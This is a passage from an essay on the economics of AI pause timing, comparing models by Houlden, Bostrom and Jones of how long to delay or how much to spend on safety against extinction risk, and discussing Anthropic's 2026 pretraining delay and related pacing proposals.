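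Suppose AI would raise growth to 10 percent and safety work cuts the remaining extinction risk by a tenth each year. If the risk starts at 20 percent, a log planner waits 12 years to adopt the AI, until the risk is just under 6 percent. A planner with γ = 2 waits 30 years, until it is below 1 percent. If the risk starts at 5 percent, the log planner adopts at once and the planner with γ = 2 waits 14 years (own calculation). Thirty years of steady safety progress is a very optimistic assumption, but the gap between the two planners would remain if progress were faster.

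In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Houlden adds the option of waiting to Jones's simpler model, in which the planner chooses how many years to run a dangerous AI. He first assumes that the economy grows at 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off. If utility is nearly logarithmic and running the AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent extinction risk each year, the best running time drops from 37 years to 15. This lowers the total extinction risk from 31 to 14 percent (own calculation).

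Houlden then adds a six-month pause for safety work before the AI starts. He assumes that the AI would bring growth of 30 percent and that the pause would lower the 1 percent hazard by a twentieth or a tenth. The effect of the pause on the value of the future ranges from a loss of about 0.4 percent to a gain of 3.27 percent. He finds a gain only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is also low or the pause lowers the hazard by a tenth.

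The part about curvature is doubtful, because in the same set-up with γ = 2 and a discount rate of 2 or 4 percent, the pause produces a small gain of 0.05 to 0.2 percent (own calculation). Houlden also calculated how long the best pause would be if the hazard kept falling. His examples include a 5-year pause, which lowers the yearly hazard to 0.6 percent, and a 13-year pause, which lowers it to 0.27 percent. In August 2025 he added a warning that the code for these pause lengths contained an error, and that correcting it yields more cases where a pause is worthwhile. His general point about the baseline is more reliable than his pause lengths.

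### If only people alive today count

Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence reaches a much less patient answer. He again counts only people alive today, leaves out economic growth, and asks which launch date gives them the longest expected life. If the extinction risk starts at p and safety work lowers it at rate r, the best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) ]

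where m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates without and with AI, 1/40 and 1/1,400 as before. When the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once.

With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, they should wait eight months. The planner in the growth model waited 12 or 30 years in the same situation. Bostrom gives these optimal delays for other cases:

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
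|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | none | none | 6.8 months |
| 20 percent | none | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50 percent | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80 percent | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

If AI safety improves slowly, launching immediately is often better, because people would die of old age before the AI became much safer. If safety improves very quickly, there is no need to wait long.

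The reason to hurry is the enormous gain in lifespan. With each year of waiting, 2.5 percent of people lose their chance at 1,400 years. When Bostrom discounts future years at 3 percent, the wait in the 20 percent case grows from eight months to 2.6 years. Discounting has the opposite effect in the growth model, where it makes waiting less attractive. Bostrom notes that this reversal also occurs in his model if life after AI is sufficiently better than life before it.

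Bostrom also drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Researchers who can study the finished system should learn much faster than those who have to guess at it, but the easy discoveries will run out. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent a year for five years and 2 percent a year after that. Whether the risk is 20 or 50 percent when the system is ready, the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years. Bostrom's summary of the advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," means developing the AI quickly and then pausing briefly before using it.

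A pause can also reveal how dangerous the system is, which is useful if the answer could change the decision. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be zero or 20 percent, and a year of testing would show which. With γ = 2, the planner would refuse the AI today, when the average risk is 10 percent. Waiting for the test is better than adopting or refusing now, because the planner can adopt if the AI proves safe. A log planner would adopt even at a 20 percent risk, so has no reason to wait for the result (own calculation).

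In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's paper. He reads it as mostly a case for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and that he has left the interests of future generations, which could change the answer completely, for later work. He cites his own 2003 paper, which showed that very long delays can be best for someone who counts all future people, provided the delays reduce extinction risk.

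### Buying safety with money

Instead of waiting for safer AI, people could give up some consumption to pay for safety work. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) takes the arrival of AI as given and examines how much of GDP should go towards making it safer. Jones compares the problem to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent.

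In the model from Jones's January 2025 draft, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which extinction either happens or the risk passes. Without safety spending, the risk is 1 percent. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The person is selfish, with γ = 2, and values their remaining life at 180 years of consumption. The best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year.

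Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random ones. The risk varied between 0 and 2 percent, the share of it that spending could remove varied between none and all, and the value of a life varied between $5 million and $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. When the risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

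In a third of the original runs, the best amount was nothing. This happens when even the first dollar would save less than a dollar's worth of life, or roughly when

effectiveness × years × value of the removable risk < 1

In the main case, effectiveness is 0.5 and there are ten years to spend the money. The removable risk is 0.5 percent of a remaining life worth about 120 years of consumption by then, after discounting, or 0.6 years. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3, well above 1. If money were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the person should spend nothing. The person should also spend nothing if the initial risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. The average of 8 percent therefore depends on the ranges Jones chose for how well safety spending works, for which he has no direct evidence.

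If spending on safety does reduce the risk, it sacrifices much less welfare than delay. Spending 1 percent of everyone's consumption for ten years lowers the planner's welfare about as much as a 0.02 percentage point increase in extinction risk. A one-year delay of AI that brings 10 percent growth lowers welfare about eight times as much as that spending with γ = 2, and more than forty times as much under log utility (own calculation). However, some kinds of safety work may need time as well as money, and a pause without any spending may achieve little. Houlden makes this point about his own model, in which the risk falls simply because the pause happens.

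### When waiting does not reduce the risk

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail or backfire. Work could move to less careful developers or secret military projects. Computer chips could keep improving in the meantime, making progress after the pause more sudden and dangerous. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He considers a pause by a single leading company relatively attractive, because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up. But such a pause can last only as long as the company's lead, which he puts at a few months at most.

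Competition also changes the planner's alternative. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a reader argues that stopping alone is a bad bet for a company that sees an 80 percent chance of success if it builds the AI and 60 percent if a rival does. If the rival is certain to go ahead and its AI would bring the same growth, growth doesn't affect the comparison, and the threshold is the rival's 40 percent risk for any γ. If the rival might hold back, the threshold lies between the rival's risk and the usual threshold. With γ = 2, the planner would accept the company's 20 percent risk once the chance that the rival goes ahead exceeds 43 percent (own calculation). The argument is valid, but every company can make it, and each has an incentive to believe that its own AI would be safer.

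More than a thousand employees of AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had, on its own, briefly put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay runs from November 2026 to January 2027, at least six weeks, and could be extended if safety progress is unsatisfactory, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It is meant to improve the model's alignment and the company's security, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks substantial in a race where American companies are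 rarely more than a few months apart.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, expect a far smaller effect on the technology. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in their model, though they think this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

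This means the delay does little to slow AI down, but it also gives up little of AI's benefits. If those benefits also arrive three days later, a log planner expecting 10 percent growth would need a cut in extinction risk of only 0.006 percentage points to justify the delay (own calculation). Anthropic gets six weeks to work on the safety of one model. Whether that reduces the overall risk by even this much depends on how much of the danger comes from that model and how much from competitors' models.

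Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the previous frontier model, which is only slightly worse.

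Gaining a whole year would take joint action. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies move computing power from making models more capable to safety research and serving customers. It roughly estimates that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would gain about a year.

Amodei and his critics disagree about whether a delay of that length would be enough. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China, because the American lead is too short. Larsen and Dean also think one year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up a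 more durable agreement.
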